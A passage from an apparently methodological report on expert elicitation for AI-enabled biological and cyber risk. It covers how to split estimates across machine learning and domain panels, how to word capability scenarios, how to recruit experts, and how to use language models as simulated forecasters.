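This is the domain panel's original figure, so the answer has not changed. But the panel could only have reached 0.30 by guessing the 0.4 chance of usable help, and different guesses lead to very different overall answers. A virologist who assumed that everyone would get usable help would have said 0.6, for an overall answer of 0.155, while one who assumed that nobody would get it would have said 0.1, for an overall answer of 0.08. Making the chance of usable help a separate variable also lets the organisers update it when models change. If a new generation of models handled badly worded questions well enough to raise it to 0.8, success at the top level would be 0.50 and the overall answer 0.14.

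Neither panel is well placed to estimate the chance of usable help, because that depends on how novices work with models. People who have watched novices use models in a laboratory are the most likely to know, but there are few of them.

Records from trials can help. The reanalysis of the cloning task by Rodriguez and colleagues does the same calculation with measured data, using a workable plan in place of usable help. However, some participants probably got their plan from their own reading and not from the model. Jackson and colleagues expect trials to become more important as AI spreads into ordinary work, because it will be harder to find out what attackers could have done without AI.

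Every added variable also means more questions. Three levels require five numbers rather than six, because two of the level probabilities determine the third. Adding usable help at all three levels raises the count to eleven. It makes sense to add usable help only where it could change the answer substantially, which here is the top level.

### When separate panels' answers fit together

Even if the levels are well chosen, it may not be valid to combine the two panels' numbers in one calculation. Statisticians have studied this problem for other systems in which each panel is responsible for one part. After the Chernobyl accident, European institutes built a decision system for nuclear emergencies called RODOS, with separate modules for the release of radioactive material, its spread and its effects on people. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support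 Systems* (Smith, Barons and Leonelli, 2015) recounts that the modules ended up passing one another only their average forecasts, which ignored the uncertainty. The paper derives conditions under which panels can contribute separately and still produce a consistent whole.

Their test is whether one imaginary person could adopt all the panels' judgements and reason from them without contradiction. To pass it, the panels must agree beforehand on the variables and how they depend on one another. In one of their examples, one panel estimates the chance that food is contaminated and another the chance that quality controls are adequate. The second panel must give separate figures for contaminated and uncontaminated food, because nobody can work out from an overall figure how often the two events occur together. Similarly, a virologist who gives a single success rate "with AI" has mixed in a private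 forecast of AI progress that no formula can remove.

Smith and colleagues prove that the imaginary person can adopt every panel's judgements, and that each panel can go on updating its own part alone, if the panels' answers are enough to calculate the result and four conditions hold:

- All the evidence in use is either common to every panel or belongs to the panel whose quantities it concerns.
- A panel's own evidence reveals nothing about another panel's quantities.
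- No panel holds evidence that another would want to use for its own quantities.
- Given only the common evidence, learning one panel's quantities would not change anyone's view of another's.

These conditions easily fail when panels share data. Smith and colleagues imagine two panels that study the same 100 items, each looking for a different feature. Each panel finds its feature in half of the items, so the organisers multiply the two results and estimate that 25% of the items have both features. But only five items actually have both, so someone who saw all the data would estimate about 5%, a fifth of the combined estimate.

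The 2025 laboratory trial could cause a similar problem. Its disappointing result might mean that the models were less capable than their test scores suggested, or that laboratory work is harder than people thought. If the machine learning panel takes the first view and lowers its probabilities for the higher levels to 0.25 and 0.05, the answer falls from 0.11 to 0.082. If the domain panel takes the second view and lowers its success rates to 0.05, 0.07 and 0.20, that change alone reduces the answer to about 0.080. If both panels make their changes, the answer falls to about 0.063, because each panel has attributed the whole disappointing result to its own part of the problem.

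Smith and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance which evidence each panel may use. The simplest rule here would be to assign the trial to the domain panel. The trial used known models, so it is evidence about success at their capability level, and the machine learning panel can use other tests to forecast later levels. This rule prevents the panels from counting the same result twice, though it is imperfect because the trial also showed how poor the models' advice could be.

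According to *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (2017), the panels often need only agree on how the variables are related and supply a few summary figures each. *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) describes an application in which each panel supplies a short list of such figures and answers any questions about them. An AI risk model could work the same way, so that a critic who doubts the 0.30 could question the virologists who supplied it.

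### Experiments on splitting questions

Psychologists have compared split and direct estimates since the 1970s, with mixed results. The experiment closest to sequential conditioning is *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and by way of a related event. In the split version, they gave conditional probabilities, which the experimenters combined mathematically. The combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire.

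One reason is that averaging reduces random error. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula for how errors in the parts affect the combined estimate. In the three-level example, the error in the answer is about 63% as large as the error in each of the domain panel's success rates if those rates have independent random errors of the same size and the level probabilities are exact. But averaging does not reduce an error that affects every level, such as a general underestimate of how hard the laboratory work is.

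Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) found no such benefit in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*. Their 36 participants forecast real events, and forecasts the researchers calculated from separate and conditional probabilities were no better calibrated than direct forecasts of the same combinations. The study was small, but its use of real forecasts makes it more relevant to AI risk than studies that use general knowledge questions.

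Splitting can also make estimates much worse, but it usually helped with the very large and unfamiliar quantities in *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994). In that study, 280 people estimated ten quantities, either directly or by estimating components to multiply together. Six of the quantities were very large and unfamiliar, such as the number of car accidents a year in the United States. The typical direct estimate of car accidents was wrong by a factor of 93, and the typical split estimate by a factor of less than 2. Across the six quantities, the median gain from splitting was about fourfold, calculated by dividing one error factor by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong report a gain of roughly 20-fold because they subtract the error factors instead.

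Splitting worsened the estimates for three of the four smaller quantities. For the number of Argentine immigrants to the United States each year, the typical error rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. People were as uncertain about each component as about the total, so multiplying the components compounded the errors. Errors in the same direction are especially damaging. If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

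If this pattern carries over to probabilities, it supports splitting a whole risk estimate into nodes more strongly than it supports splitting a node further. Few people have any intuition for a yearly epidemic risk of 0.15%, but a laboratory success rate of 10% is easier to picture. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen, and that more experience with the individual events did not reduce the overestimate. This is another reason to split long chains of events. However, splitting can lead to underestimates if experts forget that the later probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps.

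In all of these experiments, the same kind of person answered the whole question and the parts. None tested the main argument for sequential conditioning, which is that different people each know one of the parts. That argument is plausible, because one person may have to guess at a part that is routine for another. But a person who answers every part can keep the same situation in mind throughout, while two separate panels may have different situations in mind.

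### When to ask the whole question

Two panels can agree on a capability level but imagine different systems. The machine learning experts might give the top level a probability of 0.15 because they expect an agent that plans experiments and checks the results on a computer. The domain experts might put the probability of success at that level at 0.30 because they picture a patient AI tutor that looks at photographs of a beginner's samples. The product, 0.045, then isn't a valid estimate for either system. Each panel's answers can be internally consistent, so neither panel has reason to notice the mismatch.

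Asking the whole question avoids this problem because each expert has to imagine one complete situation, from the model to the laboratory bench. It is the better choice when the capability level can't be described without also saying how people would use the model, when the parts are as hard to estimate as the whole, or when someone has measured the whole directly. For example, a modeller who needs the success rate of Boston undergraduates with mid-2025 models should start from the trial's 5.2%, since estimating a capability level and a conditional success rate would only add guesswork. The disadvantage is that most experts will again have to guess about a field they don't know.

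Organisers can ask for both kinds of estimate and compare them. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes such a check for language models, which takes seven separate questions when there are three levels: one for the overall probability, three for the levels and three for success at each level. The model answers each question without access to its other answers, so it cannot adjust them to match. The paper measures the mismatch as the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If experts directly estimate 0.20 and the split method gives 0.11, the difference is about 0.7, so the odds from the direct estimate are about twice as high. For language models, making the level probabilities sum to 1 removed at most about a quarter of the average mismatch, so most of it had other causes.

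The order of the questions also matters when people answer them. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), participants considered decisions in politics, consumer products and sport. They estimated the parts of each decision and then re-estimated the probability of the action itself. An expert who changes the direct estimate after working through the parts has probably noticed something new. If the direct estimate stays far from the one calculated from the parts, the organisers should ask the experts to describe the AI model and the novice they had in mind, because a mismatch could explain the gap.

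## Describing an AI capability to domain experts

A capability scenario is a short written description of what a hypothetical AI model can do. Experts take it as given when they estimate what would follow. Two panels that work from the same scenario are less likely to picture different AI systems. If the scenario leaves something out, domain experts have to guess the missing details about the AI, and their answers then differ for reasons unrelated to their field.

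### Four ways to state a capability

| Form | Example | What the domain expert must still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest benchmark task solved | The model solves a hacking puzzle that took the fastest human team four hours | Whether skill at puzzles carries over to real networks, and whether attackers could make use of it |
| Score relative to specialists | The model matches the best of five teams of virologists on a written test | Whether a beginner could draw on that knowledge, and what else such a model could do |
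| Result of a hypothetical trial | With the model, an extra 10% of science graduates complete the laboratory work | How attackers differ from trial participants, and their conditions from the trial's |
| Narrative of the model at work | An account of a beginner's month in the laboratory with the model | How typical the story is |

Describing an AI capability with a trial result instead of a test score leaves less for the virologist to guess but makes forecasting harder for the machine learning expert. Someone who has followed benchmark scores for years can extrapolate them, but forecasting a trial result requires predicting how beginners will behave in a laboratory. If the scenario states that 11% of science graduates succeed with the model's help, it also gives away the answer to the laboratory node. Trial results are therefore better suited to later nodes, such as how many people would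 attempt an attack once the laboratory work became easier. Righetti used them in this way.

Comparisons with specialists can mislead people who don't know the test. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how virologists submitted questions from their own laboratory work for the Virology Capabilities Test. After 322 questions passed review, other virologists answered those that matched their specialties. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, these virologists averaged 22.1% even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of them. A domain expert who hears only the 94% figure may assume the model is a reliable adviser, but o3 got more than half of the questions wrong. Hong and colleagues studied novices who had models of that generation, and few completed the core tasks.

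A condition such as "at least as good as the best team" also has no upper limit. It covers o3 and all of its successors, so two experts can accept it and still imagine very different models. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and the top score on the virology test's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period. SecureBio later tested an unreleased model that outscored every model it had tried before.

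Narratives can include what scores omit, such as how the model responds when a beginner sends a blurred photograph or a vague question. But a story has only one outcome, and if the beginner succeeds, experts will probably find success easier to imagine and rate it as more likely, whatever the model's average performance. It is safer to give a success rate alongside the story, and to have the model fail in the story about as often as it would in practice.

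### The Cybench pilot

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the benchmark form on one node of a cyber risk model. The node was the chance that a cybercrime group that already has access to a large company succeeds in developing and deploying malicious software there.

Murray and colleagues described the AI model using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, and AI models that fail at the quicker puzzles rarely solve the slower ones. Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked the experts to estimate the criminal group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve. They gave the experts a baseline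 of a 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. They also told the experts to assume that the group had access to the model's full capabilities and could use it however they liked.

The two-hour online workshop followed the IDEA protocol. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a summary and give a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise it. Of the 20 specialists invited, nine attended, in two groups, and seven completed all five tasks. Murray and colleagues excluded two people who had misread the question, leaving five complete sets of answers. The table averages the second estimates in the paper's appendix. The first two rows also include estimates from two people who left halfway through.

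| Fastest human team's time | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a success rate of 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that saturates the benchmark, meaning it solves nearly everything in it. The individual answers behind the second range varied more widely than the range itself. For the hardest puzzle, the five answers were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, so the average of 58% is at least 12 points away from every one of them.

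Both groups had the same materials, and Murray and colleagues had placed people from the same organisation in different groups. Even so, the groups came to interpret the puzzles differently. Group A reasoned that many cybercrime groups have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them greatly. It also thought the puzzles that took longest were close to real work. Group B reasoned that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while a real attack involves many connected ones. It also thought that few criminals know how to use a language model effectively.

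The scenario did not specify how strong the company's defences were, how well the criminals could use language models or how long they had, and participants asked about all three. The experts also made different assumptions about whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and on the first attempt or after several.

Discussion helped people within each group agree, but it did not bring the two groups' estimates closer. On the four-hour puzzle, the gap between the group averages grew from 18 points to 25 after discussion. At the last puzzle, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from the puzzle's difficulty to whether it was "representative of a real network environment". With only two or three people left in each group, the split could be due to chance in who was in which group. But if the panel had met as one group, the organisers might have seen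 only one of the two views.

The question also mentioned only creating the software, while the node covered deploying it as well. At least one expert counted the AI model's help in moving around the company's network, which belongs to the next node of the risk model. If experts also count that help when they estimate the next node, the final risk estimate will include it twice.

The model scores in the pilot date from 2024, when the leading models reliably solved most puzzles that took human teams up to 32 minutes and few that took longer. Models have improved so much since then that the estimates for the hardest puzzles are probably the relevant ones now, and the groups disagreed most on those. Four Cybench puzzles took human teams longer than any that the experts saw. Once a model solves those too, the benchmark can't distinguish it from a better model, so a scenario needs another measure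 of capability.

### The virology test condition

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a 2025 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute described AI capabilities to 46 experts and 22 superforecasters using test scores and trial results. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. Respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first unconditionally and then under 13 scenarios in which AI models achieved certain results in the first quarter of 2026.

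The forum post *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* gives the median yearly risk by group for two of the conditions:

| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| Models match or beat the best team on the virology test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Trials show that models help 10% of non-experts to make influenza virus and 90% to obtain DNA that could be misused, and models write plausible attack plans | 2.3% | 3% |

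The institute describes the two groups' results as similar. That description fits the third row, where both medians are nearly eight times the baseline, better than the second, where the test score raised the experts' median fivefold but did not quite double the superforecasters'. The superforecasters may have been more sceptical that a high test score would mean practical help. The third condition differs from the second in content as well as form, so the comparison can't show that the form alone made the difference.

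Another result suggests that experts inferred a lot from the test score. When told to assume that AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, they gave a median estimate of 1.25%, slightly below the 1.5% for a top score on the virology test. The difference is too small to mean much with 46 experts, but one would expect the influenza figure to be several times higher, because a model that lets half of non-experts make a live virus seems far more dangerous than one that does well on written questions. Perhaps the experts took the top score as a sign of many other, unstated abilities.

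Most respondents expected models to match the best team only after 2030, but the condition required them to imagine this happening within about a year. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and the respondents did not know that SecureBio was testing models for that ability. By April 2025, o3 had met the condition. SecureBio reports that models had begun to outscore individual virologists in February 2024, so part of the surprise was about abilities that models already had when the survey began.

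It does not follow that the experts' risk estimate should now be 1.5%. A conditional estimate includes everything the expert would infer from the condition, and those inferences can turn out to be wrong. In the following invented example, an expert gives a 10% chance that the models of early 2026 can coach beginners through laboratory work. The yearly risk is 2% if they can and 0.1% if they can't, so the unconditional risk is

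0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.29%.

The expert also thinks that models able to coach beginners would have a 50% chance of passing the virology test, and other models only a 2% chance. If models do pass, the probability that they can coach beginners rises to

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.74,

and the risk rises to 1.5%. These figures roughly reproduce the survey's medians. But suppose the expert then learns that the test is easier than it seemed, and that models unable to coach anyone have a 20% chance of passing. The probability that a passing model can coach beginners is now only 0.22, and the risk is about 0.5%. The test result is the same, but it has become weaker evidence of danger. The results of the 2025 laboratory trial point in this direction.

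A later survey also found no sign of a jump to 1.5%. After models had met the condition, Parry and colleagues asked 77 other experts and superforecasters almost the same question about 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. Some of them may not have known about the test result, and they may have started from a lower baseline than the original panel. TIME reports that the Forecasting Research Institute planned to question its original experts again, which would better test whether people raise their estimates as much as they said they would.

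Organisers should therefore test current models against each condition shortly before an elicitation starts. If a model already meets the condition, they can name that model, give its results, and ask experts to estimate the present risk. They should keep earlier conditional answers as a record of what experts believed, but not use them in place of the new estimates.

The number of scenarios also affects who takes part. The forum post *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* notes that the institute invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and that 3% completed the survey. People who already worry about AI and epidemics are probably more willing to give that much time, which could have raised the baseline. It is less clear that self-selection would change the ratio between conditions. Still, researchers who need estimates for only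 three capability levels have good reason to ask about those three rather than all thirteen.

### Writing the scenario

The questions raised in the Cybench pilot suggest what a scenario should specify:

- Reliability: what percentage of tasks of a stated kind the model gets right, and not merely that it "can" do them.
- Attempts: how many tries the user gets, and whether the user can recognise a right answer.
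- Tools: whether the model only answers questions or can also search the web, read photographs or run programs.
- User skill: the user's training in the field and practice with language models.
- Time: how long the user has, in total hours as well as weeks.
- Safeguards: whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and whether the user can get round the refusals.

The description has to give a model's reliability together with the number of attempts, because repeated attempts can make an unreliable model much more likely to succeed at least once. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. This helps only a user who can tell which attempt worked. An attacker can often run a program and see the result at once, but someone in a laboratory may need a week to find out that the advice was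 wrong. The attempts may also not be independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

Experts' answers also depend heavily on safeguards. In the influenza scenario, the experts' median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing refusals and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Two experts who agree about everything else could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of three if only one of them assumes these safeguards.

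Murray and colleagues treated access to the model as a separate probability and asked only about success given access. That keeps the question clear, but the modeller must also count attackers who never get access. Suppose half of the criminal groups get access and 35% of those succeed, while the rest succeed at the baseline rate of 25%. The overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.30. Counting only the groups with access would give 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175, which would wrongly imply that the model's existence makes criminals less successful.

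The laboratory node from the 2025 trial can serve as an example. A poor version of the question would be:

> An AI model has expert-level knowledge of virology. How likely is it that a novice could use it to do the laboratory work?

It leaves "expert-level", "novice" and "the laboratory work" undefined, and an expert could read "how likely" as the chance that one person succeeds or the chance that anybody does. A repaired version might read:

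> Suppose one hundred undergraduates use an AI model to help them with three tasks, which are growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. None has more than two weeks' practical experience of the techniques, and all have taken a four-hour course in using language models. Each has 156 hours over eight weeks in a stocked laboratory, may try as often as time allows, and gets no help from other people. In a 2025 trial under these conditions, 5 of 76 people with the web but no language model completed all three tasks. When a user clearly describes a failed experiment in one of the tasks, the model's first answer identifies the cause 70% of the time. Asking again usually produces the same answer. When a beginner leaves out something essential, the model asks for it half of the time and otherwise guesses. It can read photographs and search the web but cannot operate equipment,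 and it does not refuse any questions about these tasks. What are your low, high and best estimates of how many of the hundred would complete all three?

The 70% and the "half of the time" are invented, and the rest follows the trial. The virologist no longer has to guess how reliable the model is or how it responds to a vague question. They still have to estimate how far a beginner could get in the lab with such advice, and virologists who have trained beginners have some basis for doing so.

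A more detailed description also makes the machine learning panel's job harder. The probability that a real model will match any exact description, such as being right in exactly 70% of cases, is close to zero. Each scenario therefore has to stand for a range, such as all models that identify the cause between 55% and 85% of the time, and the written description is of a typical model in that range. The machine learning experts estimate the probability of the whole range, and the domain experts estimate success for the typical model. Where the machine learning experts can't forecast a detail, such as how often models will ask for missing information, it is better to write two versions of the scenario and see whether the domain experts' answers differ. If they barely differ, the detail can be left out.

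### Signs that a scenario has failed

Murray and colleagues showed every expert the puzzles from quickest to slowest, and some participants said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. An expert who does this can produce a smooth upward curve without thinking much about any single level. One member of Group B gave answers of 25.5%, 27%, 30%, 33% and 38%, which could reflect a considered view or a habit of adding a little each time. Organisers can check for this habit by giving half of the panel the levels in descending order and comparing the two halves' answers at the same level. They should mix both orders within each discussion group, since otherwise a difference between the groups could look like an effect of order.

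An expert whose answer ignores the baseline has usually misread the question. In the pilot, one expert's first estimate for the seven-minute puzzle was 75%, three times the baseline, and it fell to 30% after discussion. Sometimes, though, the expert has understood the question and disagrees with the baseline, which the organisers need to know because the estimate of uplift depends on the baseline. It is harder to notice when experts rely on the baseline too much. Those who have just read the figure 25% may stay close to it even if they would have said 10% or 50% unprompted. Asking some experts for their own baseline before showing them the supplied one would reveal how much they disagree with it.

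An expert who gives the same answer at every level may have stopped reading the scenarios, may think the benchmark is irrelevant, or may believe that something other than AI decides the outcome, such as the target's defences. The organisers can check by adding an extreme level, at which the model carries out the whole step without human help. If the answer still doesn't change, they should ask the expert what would change it. If the expert names the target's defences, the node may indeed hardly depend on AI, and domain experts can then estimate it alone. If the expert replies that no such model will ever exist, they are rejecting the premise, and the organisers should explain again that the machine learning panel will estimate how likely such a model is.

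## Finding experts fluent in both fields, and substitutes for them

Even a careful scenario leaves gaps that a virologist has to fill by guessing about AI. Someone who knows both fields has less to guess and can judge how the two interact. Suppose a model finds the cause of 70% of the failed experiments in a written test. It explains 90% of the well-documented faults, which make up five in every seven questions, and 20% of the unusual ones. If nine in ten of a beginner's own failures are well documented, the model will explain 83% of them, but if only three in ten are, it will explain 41%. A virologist knows what goes wrong for beginners but might assume the model will explain 70% of it, while a machine learning researcher knows that models do worse on unusual problems but not which problems beginners have. Neither has an obvious reason to tell the other what they know.

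Jackson and colleagues report a workshop's judgement that people who know both fields are necessary. This judgement is an informed opinion, not a test result. Several of the people who wrote the workshop report also work at SaferAI, the organisation behind Murray and colleagues' risk models, which depend on people with this dual expertise. Jackson and colleagues expect such people to become less rare as practical understanding of AI spreads.

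If enough of these experts existed, organisers could also ask simpler questions. A commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* suggested showing cybersecurity experts a real model not yet in wide use, listing everything it can do, and asking them directly for the yearly risk. The commenter guessed that this would work better than going through benchmark scores. It could, but only if the experts can tell what an attacker could do with the listed abilities.

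### Nine experts for one risk model

The ransomware study by Murray and colleagues illustrates how hard it is to recruit experts and how much work they have to do. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change the risk of ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert estimated the risk model's ten uncertain quantities at five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, their confidence that the truth lay between the two, and a written reason. Each expert therefore produced 200 numbers before joining an online workshop, where superforecasters led a discussion. The experts then gave a second round of estimates in their own time.

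SaferAI's methodology paper, also by Murray and colleagues, puts the work at up to a month part-time for a single risk model. This seems to have been too much. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) analysed the experts' written reasons and found that 13% of the boxes were blank. One expert's estimate for a quantity with AI was a third of the supplied baseline without AI, perhaps because the expert had lost track of the baseline.

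SaferAI built nine such risk models but used a human panel for only one. At the same acceptance rate, recruiting a separate nine-person panel for each model would have taken 387 invitations, and there may not be that many qualified people.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's range and the distance of the best guess from the group average. A correlation near 1 means the expert gave wider ranges when further from the others, and one near 0 means the two were unrelated. The nine experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

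A low correlation could mean overconfidence, but it isn't always a fault. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the check assumes everyone has the same information. If only one member of a panel has used the latest AI models, that person has good reason to disagree with the others and still give a narrow range. Organisers can't tell the best-informed expert from the most overconfident one unless they know what each person knows. Murray and colleagues chose people with a track record in cybersecurity or experience of similar studies, neither of which shows how much someone knows about AI.

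### A definition of fluency that organisers can check

The sociologists Collins and Evans distinguished contributory from interactional expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. Contributory expertise, in the words of a review in American Scientist (2008), is enough skill and tacit knowledge "to participate fully in an activity", such as running experiments. Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work.

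Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes the imitation game that Collins and Evans use to test for interactional expertise. An expert questions people who may or may not belong to the field. Collins had spent a long time among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He and one of the physicists each answered seven technical questions in writing, and nine other physicists tried to identify Collins's answers. Seven couldn't tell. In an interview for Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, Collins argued that people at this level can make judgements as good as a practitioner's. The game doesn't quite establish that, because it tests whether answers sound right to specialists, and an estimate of a success rate can sound right and still be badly wrong.

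Even so, the distinction leads to a workable definition. A person is fluent in both fields if they have done the work of one and can answer questions about the other well enough to satisfy a specialist in it. More people meet this definition than have practised both fields.

Fluency in AI also goes out of date quickly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which both novices and technical users found the harder hacking puzzles very difficult, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no security background can now solve all of those puzzles with AI agents. An expert who last tried a model in the summer of 2025 could be badly wrong about what a novice can do, so screening interviews have to cover recent use.

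The questions below would take about 20 minutes.

| Question for a biologist | Question for an offensive security specialist | Signs of fluency |
|---|---|---|
| When did you last train a beginner in the laboratory, and how did you decide that they could work alone? | When did you last test an organisation's defences with its permission, and what stopped you? | A specific, recent case that includes a failure |
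| What have you used a language model for in your field in the past three months, and when was it wrong? | The same question | A named model, a particular mistake, and how the person noticed it |
| A model doubles its score on a written biology test. Why might beginners do no better in the laboratory? | A model solves twice as many hacking puzzles. Why might attacks on companies succeed no more often? | Beginners ask poor questions and miss wrong answers; puzzles have no defenders |
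| A model is right once in ten attempts. When is that good enough for a beginner? | When is that good enough for an attacker? | Only when the user can recognise the right answer and afford the wrong ones |

A machine learning specialist would get a different opening question, such as when they last measured what a model could do and what the measurement missed. They would then answer the domain questions at a conversational level. One specialist from each field should grade the answers without knowing who gave them, since the organisers may not be able to tell whether a confident answer shows fluency.

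Screening makes recruitment harder. If half of the people who accept an invitation fail the screening, organisers need to send about 86 invitations to fill a panel of nine, at the ransomware study's acceptance rate. They can check whether screening is worthwhile by also collecting estimates from a few people who failed, and leaving those estimates out of the panel's results. If these people's answers and reasons are much like the panel's, the screening is probably too strict or tests the wrong things.

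### Who comes to know both fields

A virologist may take up machine learning because they already think the combination is dangerous. A panel of such people would give high estimates even if their study of AI had taught them nothing about the risk. Suppose that of 1,000 virologists, 200 put the yearly risk of some disaster at 2% and 800 put it at 0.2%, for an average of 0.56%. If 10% of the worried group and 2% of the others take up machine learning, 36 people will know both fields, 20 of them from the worried group. Their average estimate will be 1.2%, about twice the average for all 1,000.

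People may also become worried because of what they learn, which would make the higher estimate the better informed one, but the panel's average can't be used to tell whether this happened.

The evidence is indirect and doesn't point to a large selection effect. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the experts' baseline estimate was slightly lower than the generalist forecasters', although only a small fraction of the invited experts took part. The experts reacted more strongly to a high score on the virology test, which may mean that they understood its importance better or that they were more willing to believe that AI is dangerous.

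The survey by Parry and colleagues also allows a comparison between 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Biosecurity experts study misuse professionally and are more likely to have followed the debate about AI. They predicted less success than the virologists did for novices with language models, and were closer to the actual result. One would expect the opposite if worry had inflated their forecasts. Of the 15 most accurate respondents, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. If those five places had gone to experts from the two groups at random, biosecurity experts would have taken all of them about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that their broader background helped.

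The 15 respondents who best predicted how the novices would do were also no more worried than the rest. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample, though the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to over 0.7%. But forecasting one trial well doesn't show that someone knows both fields, and neither survey compares people who know both with otherwise similar people who know only one.

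Organisers could measure part of the effect by including one short question in the invitation, such as the person's rough estimate of the final risk. Some people who decline will still answer. In the ransomware study, such a question could have shown whether the nine who accepted were more worried than the 34 who didn't.

People who know both fields also tend to know one another. Righetti, for instance, worked on both the epidemic model and the laboratory trial. SaferAI staff wrote the ransomware study and helped write the workshop report. A panel from this circle will have read the same papers and heard the same arguments, so its members are likely to make the same mistakes. If each pair of experts has errors with a correlation of r, the average of n experts is only as precise as that of

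n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, nine experts are worth about 2.6, and eighteen are worth about 3.0. Adding one person whose errors are unrelated to the group's raises the figure from 2.6 to 3.2, so a single outsider helps more than nine further insiders. Good candidates would be security testers or laboratory scientists who use AI every day in ordinary work and have no ties to AI safety organisations.

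### Language models as simulated experts

Murray and colleagues simulated experts by having a language model answer as five cybersecurity specialists, using profiles also written by a model. One of the five leads a team that tests large companies' networks by attacking them. For each profile, the estimating model analyses a benchmark task, proposes a plausible range, checks for over- and underconfidence, considers what its figure would imply in practice, and settles on a number. The researchers then average the five answers.

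In the ransomware study, where Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human panel's by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. A risk model multiplies its quantities, so these differences compound. If the simulated estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes and the damage per attack are all 70% lower, the resulting total is 0.3³ = 0.027, or about 1/37, of the human panel's. Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

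Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with other models and a second round of estimates after feedback. (Fritz also co-wrote the original study.) Each run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. The probabilities were again close to the human experts', but the quantities were not. The table gives the median answers at the highest capability level, and its last row is the product of the two above it.

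| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts by each per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the human experts and Claude Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones, so a modeller can't correct simulated estimates by a fixed factor. Reading the models' reasons doesn't help much either, because GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave the same limits on the number of attackers, including law enforcement and a saturated market, but set them at very different levels.

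The expert profiles add less variety than their descriptions suggest. Lorenz and Fritz found that different profiles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same profile on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Five profiles on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel of five. The ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value for only 39% to 80% of questions with known answers, depending on the benchmark. Studies that use simulated experts should run several different models and report the spread of their first answers.

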